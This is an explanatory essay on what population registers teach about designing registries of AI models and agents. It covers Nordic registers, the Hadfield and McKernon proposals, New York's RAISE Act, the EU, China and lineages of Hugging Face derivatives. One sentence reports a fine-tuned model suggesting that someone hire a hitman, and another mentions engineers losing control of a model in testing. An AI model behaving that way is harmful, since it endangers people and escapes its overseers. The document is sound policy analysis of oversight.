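# What population registers teach about building registries of AI models and agents

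## What a population register is, and what an AI registry would list

A population register is a continuously updated list of the people who live in a place, with one record for each person. Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland each run a national register, which officials use to collect taxes, pay pensions and count the population. An AI registry is an official or shared list of AI models, systems or agents, with facts about each one and who is responsible for it. AI registries are new. China already registers algorithms and chatbots, and other governments are building their own lists.

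Population registers have a long history of errors and misuse. Some people have gone unregistered, clerks have entered the same person twice or failed to remove the dead, and governments have used the data for purposes they didn't mention when they collected it. Designers of AI registries will face versions of these problems. Some of the remedies will transfer, but others won't, because a person has one body and one date of birth, while a developer can copy an AI model like any other file.

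### Four kinds of record

Governments keep four kinds of record about their populations, and the word "registry" could mean any of them.

The UN Statistics Division's *United Nations Legal Identity Agenda* defines civil registration as the "continuous, permanent, compulsory and universal recording" of vital events, which are births, deaths, marriages, divorces, adoptions and a few others. In the Division's handbook on running such a system, "compulsory" means that the law names who must report each event and should set a penalty for failing to. "Universal" means that the registrar must accept every event on the territory, whatever the citizenship or migration status of the people involved, even if they report it after the deadline. "Continuous" and "permanent" mean that a standing office does the work all year round, with no end date. The family gets a certificate with legal force. Providing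 that proof is the main purpose of registration, and the statistics are a very useful by-product.

A population register holds one record for each resident, which its keeper updates after a birth, death, marriage or move so that officials can find out on any day who lives where. The UN Statistics Division's *Population registers* lists the basic contents as birth, sex, death, arrival and departure, citizenship and marital status. Norway's register also includes an address, the identity numbers of each person's spouse and parents, and a status code, which can be "disappeared". A population register depends on civil registration and soon goes out of date without steady reports of births and deaths from the registrars.

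A census counts people at one date. The UN Statistics Division (2024) asks that a census record each person separately, include everyone in a defined territory once, refer to a single point in time, come round at least every ten years and yield figures for small areas. The result can look just like a register, with a row for every inhabitant. UNECE's *Register-based statistics in the Nordic countries* (2007), published by the UN's economic commission for Europe, draws the line at updating. Nobody revises a census file when someone moves house; at the next census the enumerators collect everything again. (Statisticians can also take a census from registers, by freezing them on a chosen day. Denmark was the first country to do it entirely that way, in 1981.)

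An identity system issues numbers and cards. A number is an identifier, which only indicates which record someone means, while a card is a credential, which proves a claim about its holder. *Registers of the Swedish total population and their use in medical research* (Ludvigsson, Almqvist and colleagues, 2016) describes the Swedish personal number as a date of birth, a birth number and a check digit. People can recite a neighbour's number, so reciting a number doesn't prove who they are. Proof requires a credential such as a card, a certificate or a cryptographic key like the one Estonia ties to its personal code.

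An identity system can also cover people who are not on the population register. Sweden gives people who plan to stay less than a year a "coordination number", which does not put them on the register. It is made like a personal number but with 60 added to the day of birth, so someone born on 21 May 1968 gets a number starting 19680581. By 2015 about a million people had at some point held one.

### One person in the Swedish register

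Suppose a girl, Elin, is born in a hospital in Uppsala to parents who live in the city. The delivery nurse enters the time of birth and the sex into a computer system, which immediately generates her personal number, and the midwife or the hospital notifies the Swedish Tax Agency, which keeps the register. Before 2009 the number took two weeks. Hospitals used reserve numbers in the meantime, and because no national key matches these to personal numbers, staff sometimes failed to link a newborn's early care to the right child, especially with twins of the same sex.

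The agency then mails Elin's mother an extract showing everything it holds on the baby. The parents have three months to supply the name, according to the Swedish Tax Agency's guidance page *New parents*.

If Elin had been born at home with no midwife present, her guardians would have had to write to the agency within a month and bring her to a state service centre with a maternity or medical certificate, to make up for the lack of a professional witness. If neither parent had been on the population register, the agency would have recorded her birth in civil registration but would not have added her to the population register or given her a personal number.

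Different people report later events. If Elin marries, the wedding official reports it. If she divorces, the district court does. If she moves to Gothenburg, she has to tell the agency herself. If she dies in Sweden, the physician who confirms the death sends in the certificate.

Say that instead, at thirty, Elin takes a job in Canada for three years. Anyone leaving for a year or more must notify the Swedish Tax Agency at least a week before the move. The agency takes her off the register and re-enters her when she returns and reports again. She keeps her number for life. If she moves to Norway instead, one country's registrar notifies the other's, so her own report matters less. According to Nordic Co-operation's *Guide* to moving from Sweden, the Nordic countries have agreed that a person may be on only one of their registers at a time, and Sweden keeps her on its register until the other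 country decides to take her on.

Events are more often reported on time when professionals report them than when individuals must do it themselves. According to Ludvigsson and colleagues, virtually 100 percent of births and deaths are reported within 30 days, compared with 95 percent of immigrations and 91 percent of emigrations. Midwives report births as part of their job, but emigrants have to remember to report their own departure when they have little further use for the office. Finland divides the work in the same way. In the procedure that UNECE describes, hospitals, courts, parishes and building inspectors report almost everything, and ordinary citizens only have to report changes of address, within seven days of moving.

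The Tax Agency shares the events it records with many other organizations. Five times a week it sends new data to other authorities, including the Migration Board, the Pension Agency and Statistics Sweden, or about three million updates a year. Banks and insurers have access to part of the register, and mail-order companies can get names and addresses through a separate service. Some highly sensitive items go only to the police and the customs office. Most of what the Tax Agency holds is public, but secrecy law protects the version that Statistics Sweden keeps for statistics and research.

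### From parish books to personal numbers

The first recorded census took place in Egypt some 3,700 years ago, according to Salisbury's *Why Governments Can't Count*. Sweden's population register grew out of the local registers of parishioners that the Church of Sweden has kept since the seventeenth century. Church and state used these lists to collect taxes and enrol soldiers. In 1749 Sweden set up an office to compile national population statistics from totals the clergy sent in, while the names stayed in the parishes.

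Around the middle of the nineteenth century, municipalities in Belgium and the Netherlands began to keep registers that started from a census and were updated, household by household, as people arrived, left and died. These were population registers in the modern sense. The International Statistical Congress, a nineteenth-century forum of official statisticians, recommended that other countries introduce them too. In the 1940s, German occupiers used the Dutch registers to find Jews.

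Sweden began to issue personal numbers in 1947. The numbers let offices confidently match their records on the same person, which names and birthdays had never quite allowed. Computers then made central registers practical. According to UNECE, Norway established one in 1964, Sweden in 1967, Denmark in 1968 and Finland in 1969, each with a unique number for every person. Sweden's church continued to run population registration until 1991, when the Tax Agency took over.

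Information missing from a register when it opens tends to stay missing. When Sweden introduced personal identity numbers in 1947, officials recorded the parents of everyone aged fifteen or under, so the register still lacks links between people born in 1931 or earlier and their parents. An AI registry that opens now will have a similar gap for models already in use, whose training records are wherever their developers happened to leave them.

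Registers also take years to become reliable. Norway set up a register of employees in 1978, but its statisticians did not consider the employment data good enough for a census until 2001. The same process took a few years in Denmark, Finland and Sweden. UNECE is probably right that this happens because reporting procedures rarely work from the first day, particularly where the public has to do the reporting.

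### Legibility

The usual explanation for why states built population registers is what the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility. A state can tax, conscript or protect only what its officials can see, and officials in a capital city can't see much. Villagers know who farms which strip of land and which of four Johns owes money, but outsiders don't, so the state imposes systems that outsiders can read. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) summarises Scott's examples: official maps that attach a taxpayer to each plot, and fixed surnames, which the Qin dynasty began to impose in China in the fourth century BCE.

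States first recorded their populations to collect taxes and raise armies, but the records came to serve other purposes too. Salisbury points out that the British census of 1851 was the first there to ask about disabilities, which matters far more for planning hospitals and schools than for taxation or war. People without documents can be shut out of anything from basic health care to a bank account. Being visible to the state therefore has both drawbacks and benefits, and the balance depends on how the state uses the information.

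Legibility also reduces accuracy, because a standard form has to leave things out. The Swedish register allows one address per person. In 2012 some 480,000 Swedish children had parents who lived apart, and about 35 percent of those children had two homes, so the register could not record both homes for roughly 170,000 children. Officials know this and accept it, since allowing a second address would complicate every use of the register's address data. The people who choose the fields for an AI registry will face a similar choice between accuracy and simplicity.

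Hadfield, a legal scholar, uses Scott's idea to argue that recent AI has become illegible to the state. Older AI systems were part of a known product from a known company, such as a bank's tool for scoring loan applications. A general-purpose model can be used in almost any product, its makers can't fully explain its behavior, and trade secrecy covers how they built it. Although regulators can buy a car and crash-test it, they have no similar way to examine how a leading model was trained. She and two colleagues therefore proposed in 2023 that developers register their most advanced models with a national agency. They set the threshold just beyond the largest model then available because they reasoned that registration should start where officials' knowledge ends, whether or not danger also starts there.

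This is a better argument for disclosure than for a particular threshold, since officials may know just as little about a small model as about a large one. Legibility is also not a neutral first step, because a registry can give the registrar power over deployment. Hadfield's proposal would require commercial buyers to check that a model is registered, and she notes that suspending a registration could then quickly halt the model's deployment. She considers this an advantage, but someone with less confidence in the registrar will see it as the main objection.

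### What there is to register in AI

A *model* here is a very large neural network. The computer turns an input such as a question into numbers, performs a vast number of additions and multiplications on them, and turns the result back into text or an image. The *weights* are the numbers inside the network that determine what those operations do. A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets them during training by trial and error on a large body of data, so engineers can't read a model's behaviour off its weights as they might read it off ordinary code. The weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone who has the files and enough hardware can run the model.

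*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to set a model's weights. Lawmakers like it because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, and legal definitions of the term usually rely on training compute. A *fine-tuned derivative* is a model made by training an existing one further, usually at a small fraction of the original cost.

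An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task through its own actions, such as sending messages, buying things or running code. The person or company it acts for is its *principal*. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, has proposed testing whether an agent can turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. To succeed, the agent might commission market research, sign supply contracts, hire people and set prices. An *instance* is one running copy of a model or agent. A popular model may have a great many instances running at once, all from identical weights, each working for a different person.

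The reason to register differs for each of these. A government might register models to learn what exists, who built it and what the builder knows about its risks. It might want to know who holds a model's weights, because a developer can't recall them after publishing them. Training compute can be recorded in an entry and used to decide who has to file one. Derivatives are candidates because further training can change a model's conduct in unintended ways. Hadfield cites researchers who fine-tuned a model on examples of insecure computer code and found that it also suggested hiring a hitman to deal with an annoying spouse. She compares agents to companies, which must register a name and an address so that a person with a grievance knows where to send legal papers. Instances are the weakest candidates for an official list because most last only minutes, but whoever investigates an accident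 will want to know which running copy did what, so someone has to keep a record.

An AI registry could copy any of the four population records. If developers file once, when they launch a model, the registry is a birth register. To work like a population register, it would also need to record new versions, changes of ownership and withdrawals. By UNECE's definition, a list that its keeper can't update is not a register. A one-off survey of the models in use across government on a given day would be a census. Issuing numbers and cryptographic keys to agents would create an identity system.

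The midwife's role in reporting births is harder for an AI registry to copy. Swedish births reach the register quickly because midwives, who have no stake in hiding them, file the reports. When a training run ends, the developer may be the only party that knows for certain what it produced. A cloud company that rented out the chips is the nearest thing to an outside witness, and it can see the size of the job more easily than its purpose.

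### Who is missing, and who is there by mistake

*Completeness* is the share of the people or things a register should list that it does list. *Under-coverage* means people or things that should be on the register but are missing. *Over-coverage* means entries for people or things that are dead or gone, or that never existed.

Suppose a hamlet has ten residents and a register with ten entries. Eight of the entries match residents. The other two belong to a man who died abroad and a woman who emigrated; neither the death nor the move was reported. Two residents, a newborn and a lodger who never registered, have no entry. Completeness is 80 percent, because the register lists eight of the ten residents. Under-coverage is the two missing residents, 20 percent of the hamlet, and over-coverage is the two outdated entries, 20 percent of the list.

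The total of ten is exactly right. A finance minister who looked only at totals would think the register perfect, while a nurse who used it to send out vaccination letters would miss two people and write to two who aren't there. (The two percentages match only because the hamlet and the list happen to be the same length. Statisticians don't always divide by the same thing, either: Statistics Sweden quotes over-coverage as a share of the population.)

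Real registers rarely have equal under-coverage and over-coverage. In Sweden, fewer than 0.1 percent of newborns go unreported for more than 30 days, and most under-coverage comes from delays. Over-coverage lasts longer because when emigrants don't report leaving, their entries look like anyone else's. Statistics Sweden put over-coverage at 0.25 to 0.5 percent of the population in 2015, but the estimate was about 0.1 percent for Nordic citizens and possibly 4 to 8 percent for people born outside the Nordic countries.

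All of these figures depend on a rule about who should be in the register. The UN's handbook says a register should include every resident regardless of migration status. Sweden's rules require, among other things, a plan to stay for at least a year, and its register leaves out people who live in the country illegally. Those people count as missing under the UN's standard but not under Sweden's. An AI registry also needs a rule about what it should list before anyone can calculate how complete it is. If a law covers only models above a certain amount of training compute, a small derivative that stays off the list isn't missing, even if it proves dangerous. If the law covers every derivative that anyone makes, nearly all of them will be missing when the registry opens.

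## Registries of frontier models: what they record and who must file

### A proposal for a short list

A registry's filing rule can be so narrow that no one has to file. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, wanted governments to register only models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Probably no one selling a model in July 2023 would have had to file. The first entry would have come from whoever trained the next, larger model, quite possibly OpenAI, which Hadfield had advised on policy since 2018.

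The threshold would combine capability with size, measured in training compute or in parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights). Above it, a developer would have to describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a government office, without handing over the model or the data. In the United States, the Department of Commerce, which already handles export controls, could run the office, as could the Department of Energy or Homeland Security. Existing law might let the work begin without a new statute, according to the proposal. A developer who gave an inadequate or deceptive description would face penalties, at the least removal from the registry. The proposal would also ban the use of unregistered models, so a developer removed from the registry would lose its customers.

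A model would not have to pass any test. Hadfield and her colleagues hoped that running the registry would teach officials what, if anything, to regulate next. Their plan differed from the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, which attached other duties to registration and would have put details of models like the one behind ChatGPT in a public database. They wanted only officials to read the disclosures, so that developers could keep their trade secrets. In her 2026 restatement, Hadfield compares this to tax, where the revenue office can examine a company's accounts without publishing them.

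The 2023 paper also predicted that the registry would separate scrupulous developers from the rest. Most developers who registered would mean no harm, but law enforcement would look more closely at anyone who avoided so light a duty. That works only if officials can find the developers who haven't registered, and a list of those who have doesn't help much with that.

Hadfield's 2026 version keeps the structure but changes what developers report. They now report a model's size by compute, quantity of training data and number of parameters. They no longer report training methods, perhaps because they guard these more closely than anything else. Instead, they report the tests they have run and what they know about the model's risks. Hadfield hopes that filing will not be a major burden, and adds that it should push companies to keep good internal records of what they are building. However, a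 developer who runs fewer tests has less to disclose, so unless the registry requires tests, an entry that reports no problems could describe either a safe model or an untested one.

### The fuller design, field by field

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked the idea up into something close to an actual form. Hadfield is one of the four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it. Their sample rule would require a developer to register any model that meets at least one of these conditions:

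- The developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations.
- The developer trained it on at least 10^14 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).
- It uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time while running.
- The developer trained it with at least 10^23 operations, and it either learned mainly from data on a dangerous subject or has shown that it makes dangerous work easier. The subjects are nuclear, chemical and biological technology, cyberattacks, and the ability of an AI system to copy or improve itself.

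McKernon and colleagues set the thresholds to exclude every model released before January 2024. By their figures, the largest training run up to September 2024 used about 10^25 operations, about a tenth of the first threshold. The last threshold is a thousand times lower than the first because a small specialised model can still be dangerous.

They would have preferred to base the rule on what a model can do, but they judged the available tests too poor. A developer can count compute, data and parameters, which serve as stand-ins for capability. The EU's register of chemicals similarly covers any substance that a company makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year, whether or not it proves harmful.

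A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in a way that a one-tonne threshold for chemicals doesn't, because developers keep learning to do more with the same compute. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight to nine months. If it halves every nine months, it halved three times between September 2024 and December 2026. A developer could then use 1.25 × 10^25 operations to reach a level of ability that took 10^26 at the start, and would not have to register the model. For this reason, they want governments to keep revising the thresholds.

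Open-weight models, which anyone can download, probably belong in the rule from the start, especially since a developer can't withdraw one later. The model with the most training data that McKernon and colleagues could find in 2024 was Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had published. Hadfield, however, treats open-weight models in her 2026 paper as considerably smaller than GPT-4 and therefore below the frontier.

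Once a model qualifies, the developer would fill in roughly the following.

| Field | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Legal and trade names, company or tax number, legal structure, address, emergency contact |
| Model | Family name, a unique name for each version, release date, whether it is on the market or recalled |
| Openness | Licence terms, and whether outsiders can get the weights, the training data and the source code |
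| Size | Total parameters, to within 10 percent, and the average number active in use |
| Compute | Operations used in training and in any later retraining or fine-tuning, to within 10 percent |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5 percent, and types of data picked from a list, such as text, voices or genetic data |
| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, kinds of input and output |
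| Hardware | Total capacity of the computing clusters, and the name of any cloud provider |
| Security | Measures that protect the weights, the training data and the code |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of whatever tests the developer has already run |
| Purpose | A few plain sentences on what the model does, and other major uses found during development |
| Monitoring | What the developer tracks after release, and what would trigger a response |

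McKernon and colleagues deliberately left some items off the form, including the location of data centres, because a leaked list would help a saboteur and governments do lose data. They cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records.

They were less consistent about whether developers should have to report where their training data come from. Their summary lists "provenance" among the required items, but in their detailed chapter they advise against requiring the source or copyright status of the data at first, because developers would resist. Hadfield's 2026 list includes sources again. Copyright holders would care a good deal about which version a legislature adopted.

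McKernon and colleagues propose that developers file before they release a model to the public. Some other US regulators require registration earlier. Drug makers have to register a new drug before clinical trials, and pesticide makers have to register before manufacture. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model could do harm before release, for instance if someone stole its weights or engineers lost control of it in testing. But they chose the later date because early entries would be unreliable and many experimental models never reach the public. As a result, a model that a company uses only internally, however capable, would never appear in the registry.

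#### Families, updates and fines

Developers release models in batches. OpenAI's GPT-3 began as eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and at least fifty models could now be called GPT-3. To avoid a separate form for each model, McKernon and colleagues suggest that a developer could register a family of models and give full details only for the strongest member on each measure. They borrow the idea from US drug regulation, where one application can cover several strengths of the same medicine.

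A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the strongest existing model in its family by a set margin, such as 20 percent. If the largest model in a family has 500 billion parameters, the developer would report only the name of a 550-billion version but would complete the whole form for a 650-billion version. A model released more than two years after the family's first registration would have to start a new family, because two models of equal size can differ greatly in ability if one is much newer.

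Developers would be tempted to put all their models into one family. To discourage this, McKernon and colleagues propose that the strictest requirement on any model in a family apply to the whole family. If one version needed stronger security, every version would. The rule is clever, but it will have little effect until someone writes such requirements.

Developers would have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought that quarterly reports, which the US Commerce Department had just proposed for frontier developers, would be a constant burden for little gain, and that yearly updates would leave the registry out of date for months at a time.

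A developer who failed to comply would pay a share of its annual turnover or a fixed sum per day. McKernon and colleagues favour a share of turnover, since the same fixed fine could ruin an academic team and go unnoticed at a large company. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. But McKernon and colleagues would rely mainly on buyers to enforce registration, by requiring them to check that a model is registered.

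Only approved officials could read the entries. The public could search for a model and learn only whether it was registered. Much of the reasoning for this secrecy is sound, because test results can show a criminal what a model is good for, and details of its design can help a rival. Another argument for a private registry is that it would face less public scrutiny and so be quicker to set up. That is true, but people who depend on the registrar to do its job might prefer the scrutiny.

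### New York registers companies

New York, the first American state to build a registry for frontier AI, chose a simpler design. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services had opened registration by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes (*New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

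Under New York's RAISE Act, only a "large frontier developer" has to register. The Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade outlet The Paypers. A young company with a lot of investment but little revenue could therefore train a very capable model without having to register.

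The registration rules are in a single section of state law, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. Because the ban covers development as well as sale, a company that keeps its model in-house still has to file. The company gives:

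- its identity and every name it does business under
- its main address and the address of each office in New York
- its significant owners
- three contacts, the first of whom must answer questions from government

The rule on owners depends on whether the company, or its ultimate parent, is private or publicly traded. A private company must name everyone who has owned 5 percent or more at any time in the past five years. A publicly traded company names only current owners of 50 percent or more. Few listed companies have such an owner, so many would file an empty list, and a laboratory wholly owned by a listed company would name only its parent. A developer that goes public therefore has to tell this office much less about its owners than before, although stock exchange rules will make it publish a lot elsewhere.

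The statement lasts two years, but the company must renew it sooner if ownership of the frontier model or anything material in the statement changes. New York's list is a register in the sense that UNECE uses for populations, because it has a procedure for keeping entries current.

Nothing on that list is about a model, so a developer with one frontier model would file the same form as a developer with nine. A population register designed this way would list maternity hospitals but not the babies born in them. The office can require more in the statement, and under the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) it may consider further reporting rules in the interest of safety and transparency. On a plain reading of the text, officials could add a list of models later without new legislation.

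#### Where the facts about models go

New York requires facts about each model, but the developer publishes them on its own website. Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a developer must post a report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the release date, the languages the model handles, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way for the public to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

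This duty covers more developers than registration does, since the basic report also applies to small frontier developers. It falls short of the McKernon design in other ways. The list does not include training compute, number of parameters or training data. Developers may include the report in the "system card" that many already publish with a new model. They may also redact trade secrets and security details, as long as they explain the redaction where they can and keep the full text for five years. Anyone comparing models across companies will have to collect these documents from each company's website.

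The office receives some facts privately. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The registries Hadfield and McKernon propose would both begin at deployment, so New York's officials may learn more about internal use than they would under either proposal.

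The state's public records law doesn't apply to the incident reports or the internal-use summaries, though the office may share them with other government bodies. From 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymised totals. The public records exemption doesn't mention the registration statements. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details, but the wording is unclear on whether the list will include owners' names.

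#### The price of not filing

A company that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing, plus whatever it owes towards the office's costs. Over a year, the penalty comes to $365,000, or about 0.07 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the rule could cover. A fine at the EU data protection maximum of 4 percent would be $20 million for the same company. Because the company must still pay its share of the office's costs, it at least can't save money by not filing.

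The state's attorney general can seek larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (Public.Law, 2026). These apply to a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, misstates its risks, hides an incident or breaks its own published safety framework. A court might well decide that a registration statement is a required document, and a company that never filed one would then risk these penalties as well as the smaller ones. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act.

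New York may soon go further. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version of the act that would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, give regulators more power to examine how companies develop models, and possibly limit the computing power they use. With these changes, registration would start to resemble a licence.

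### The European Union, China and Washington

The database in the EU's final AI Act has a different purpose from the one in the draft that Hadfield and her colleagues criticised. As adopted in 2024, before the 2026 amendments, the Act requires registration of "high-risk" AI systems, which it identifies by uses such as critical infrastructure, education, law enforcement and migration. McKernon and colleagues describe the database as mainly a directory of basic contact information, and say that other parts of the Act contain the more demanding duties, such as risk assessments and activity logs.

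One general-purpose model could therefore underlie many entries, such as an exam-marking tool from one company and a border-control tool from another, or none at all. The Act separately requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to notify the European Commission. Developers of general-purpose models must also write technical documentation covering the model's architecture and number of parameters, but this documentation is not an entry in the database of high-risk systems.

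China began earlier, announcing a national algorithm registry in 2021 and widening it with further rules in 2022 and 2023. Providers must file if their algorithm generates new content or has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". Within ten days after publication, they must submit their name, the field in which they apply the algorithm and a self-assessment report. McKernon and colleagues, who describe the rules as of September 2024, think the registry exists mainly to manage the effect of generative AI on public opinion. For that purpose, information about where the public encounters an algorithm is more useful than its training compute.

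Chinese regulators have also moved towards testing models. Hadfield describes a 2024 draft security standard, part of the licensing of AI models, under which a model must answer a set percentage of questions from a standard bank "correctly". Neither American proposal includes such a requirement. McKernon and colleagues distinguish a registry, which records what is on the market, from a licensing scheme, which decides what may go on it. A government that requires registration before release and can refuse to register a model is running a licensing scheme, even if it calls the scheme a registry.

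The US federal government briefly had something close to a model registry. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers of the largest models also had to report their security measures, who held the weights and the results of tests in which staff tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. No existing model met the main threshold in September 2024. The Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it with a statute.

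Cities have made registers too, though mostly of their own tools. New York City began one in 2019 for software that helps its agencies make decisions with a material effect on the public. Each entry gave the agency, the tool's name and purpose, and the date it came into use. Amsterdam and Helsinki keep similar registers. Because these cities are registering their own tools, they don't have to persuade or compel anyone else to file.

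Hadfield's and McKernon's proposals would register models, as Biden's order did. New York State registers companies. The EU database and the city lists register uses, and China's filings are closest to these because each entry ties an algorithm to a field of application. What a registry lists limits what an official can look up. After an accident, an official could use New York's list to find whom to call at a company, but not which models the company runs. In the EU database, the official could find an exam-marking tool and its provider, but might not learn which model the tool uses.

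| Registry | Status in December 2026 | What one entry describes | Who files | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | Proposal, restated in 2026 | A model | Developers of models beyond the largest known at the time | Size, training data, known capabilities; tests and risks added in 2026 |
| McKernon and colleagues | Proposal | A model or family of models | Developers of models that meet any one of four thresholds | Twelve or so fields, updated twice a year |
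| New York RAISE Act | Registration open; law takes effect 1 January 2027 | A company | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Names, addresses, owners, contacts |
| EU high-risk database | Adopted 2024; Act amended 2026 | A use | Providers of high-risk systems | Basic contact information |
| EU notification duty | Adopted 2024; Act amended 2026 | A model | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Notice to the European Commission |
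| China's algorithm registry | Announced 2021, widened 2022 and 2023 | An algorithm in a field of application | Providers of generative or opinion-shaping algorithms | Provider's name, field of application, self-assessment |
| US executive order of 2023 | Repealed January 2025 | A model | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Notice of training, security measures, test results |

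## What counts as one entry: models, fine-tuned derivatives and agents

Population registrars rarely have to decide what counts as one person, because each body gets one record. AI models and agents have no such physical boundary. A developer can train a copy of a model into something different, average its weights with those of another company's model, or delete it. An agent may run as a hundred instances in the morning and none by noon. An AI registry therefore needs rules for what counts as one entry.

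### Households and individuals

Registrars of people had to choose whether an entry described a household or a person. Household entries suited a state that taxed houses and land. One head answered for the whole household, and a clerk could check the entry with one visit. The Belgian and Dutch registers of the nineteenth century were organized by household. Individual entries suited a state that wanted soldiers and income tax, and such a state needed names that told people apart. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes how Spanish officials in the Philippines assigned surnames from lists arranged by province, so a clerk could tell from a stranger's name roughly where he came from.

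Registers with one entry per family can make individuals hard to trace. South Korea kept family registers until 2008, each under a head who was normally a man. A woman moved from her father's register to her husband's when she married, so anyone tracing her had to know whom she had married. Registers with one entry per person can lose the connections between people. Until about 2011, Sweden's register recorded the property where each person lived but not the flat, so statisticians couldn't tell which residents of an apartment block lived together. Links between entries can restore some of this information, which is why Norway stores the identity numbers of each person's spouse and parents.

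The model families that McKernon and colleagues propose are households in this sense, and each entry fully describes only the strongest member. Whether that is enough depends on how much the other members differ from it and on whether anyone knows which models they are.

### How a model gets descendants

Most of the evidence about model families comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and change. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, list the methods by which people make a new model from an old one. Four of them matter most for a registry:

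- Fine-tuning changes the parent's weights through further training. A cheaper variant trains a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaves nearly all the parent's weights alone.
- Quantization stores the weights with less precision, so that the model needs less memory.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models, typically by averaging them.
- Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the behaviour of a larger one.

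Of the ways to derive one model from another, only fine-tuning looks much like a birth. An adapter is useless without its parent, so a registrar could reasonably treat it as a note on the parent's entry. A quantized model is closer to a compressed copy of its parent than to a child. A merge can have several parents and may need no training, in which case a rule based on training compute will miss it. Distillation is the most awkward case because the maker needs only the parent's answers to train the new model. If the two models have no weights in common, nobody can establish the descent by comparing files.

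Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew family trees for the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. One tree starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 146 known descendants over five generations, while other lineages on the site run to nearly forty. The IBM model had eighteen direct children, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantized versions. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children of their own. A registry that gave every published file an entry would have listed IBM's model thirteen extra times at different levels of precision.

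The number of public models has kept growing. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers records for 2,942,466 public models, of which 97,940 (about 3 percent) had more than 100 downloads. A registry of every public model would therefore consist mostly of entries for models that hardly anyone uses.

Listing only the original models would leave out too much, because derivatives are a large part of what people run. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 21 percent of downloads from Hugging Face went to models made by supervised fine-tuning, 16 percent to models whose makers had continued the original training, and 4 percent to quantized models. It also reports that 7 percent went to models two or more steps away from their base. However, the use of derivatives is concentrated in a small number of them.

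### Missing and mistaken parents

A registry that lists derivatives also has to record where each came from, or it can't warn the right people when someone finds a fault in the parent. Hugging Face leaves it to uploaders to name the parent. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30 percent of models named one. The share that should have done so is unknown, because a model with no named parent may be an original or a derivative whose maker skipped the field. A population register may also lack a father's name, but its keeper knows the entry is incomplete because every child has a father.

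Horwitz and colleagues report that over 60 percent of models have no model card, the page on which a developer describes a model, and call these "lost models". A few months later, Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67 percent of models. The two figures conflict, perhaps partly because a card can contain almost nothing. The shortest card that Laufer and colleagues found was 11 characters long, and about 30 percent of derivatives had cards with wording that marked them as automatically generated. A parent model's card is also about twice as long, on average, as its child's.

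Some of the missing information can be recovered. Ajibode and colleagues studied 317,133 language models and found more than half of the fields for licence and for method of derivation empty. They trained a classifier to fill the gaps from each model's tags and its configuration file, which lists the settings needed to load the model. This raised the number of chains of descent with a method listed for every step from 31,795 to 131,788. The extra chains rely on the classifier's guesses, so they are better evidence of how much is missing than of what any one model descends from.

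*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports a crude test of how often a model's documentation identifies its base, using 2,055 cases, nearly all fine-tunes. The benchmark's copies of the model cards lack the structured field for parentage, so the test ranked the models mentioned in each card's text by order of appearance. The correct base came first about 54 percent of the time. An official using this method would identify the base for about half the models and would need other evidence for the rest, such as a comparison of the weights.

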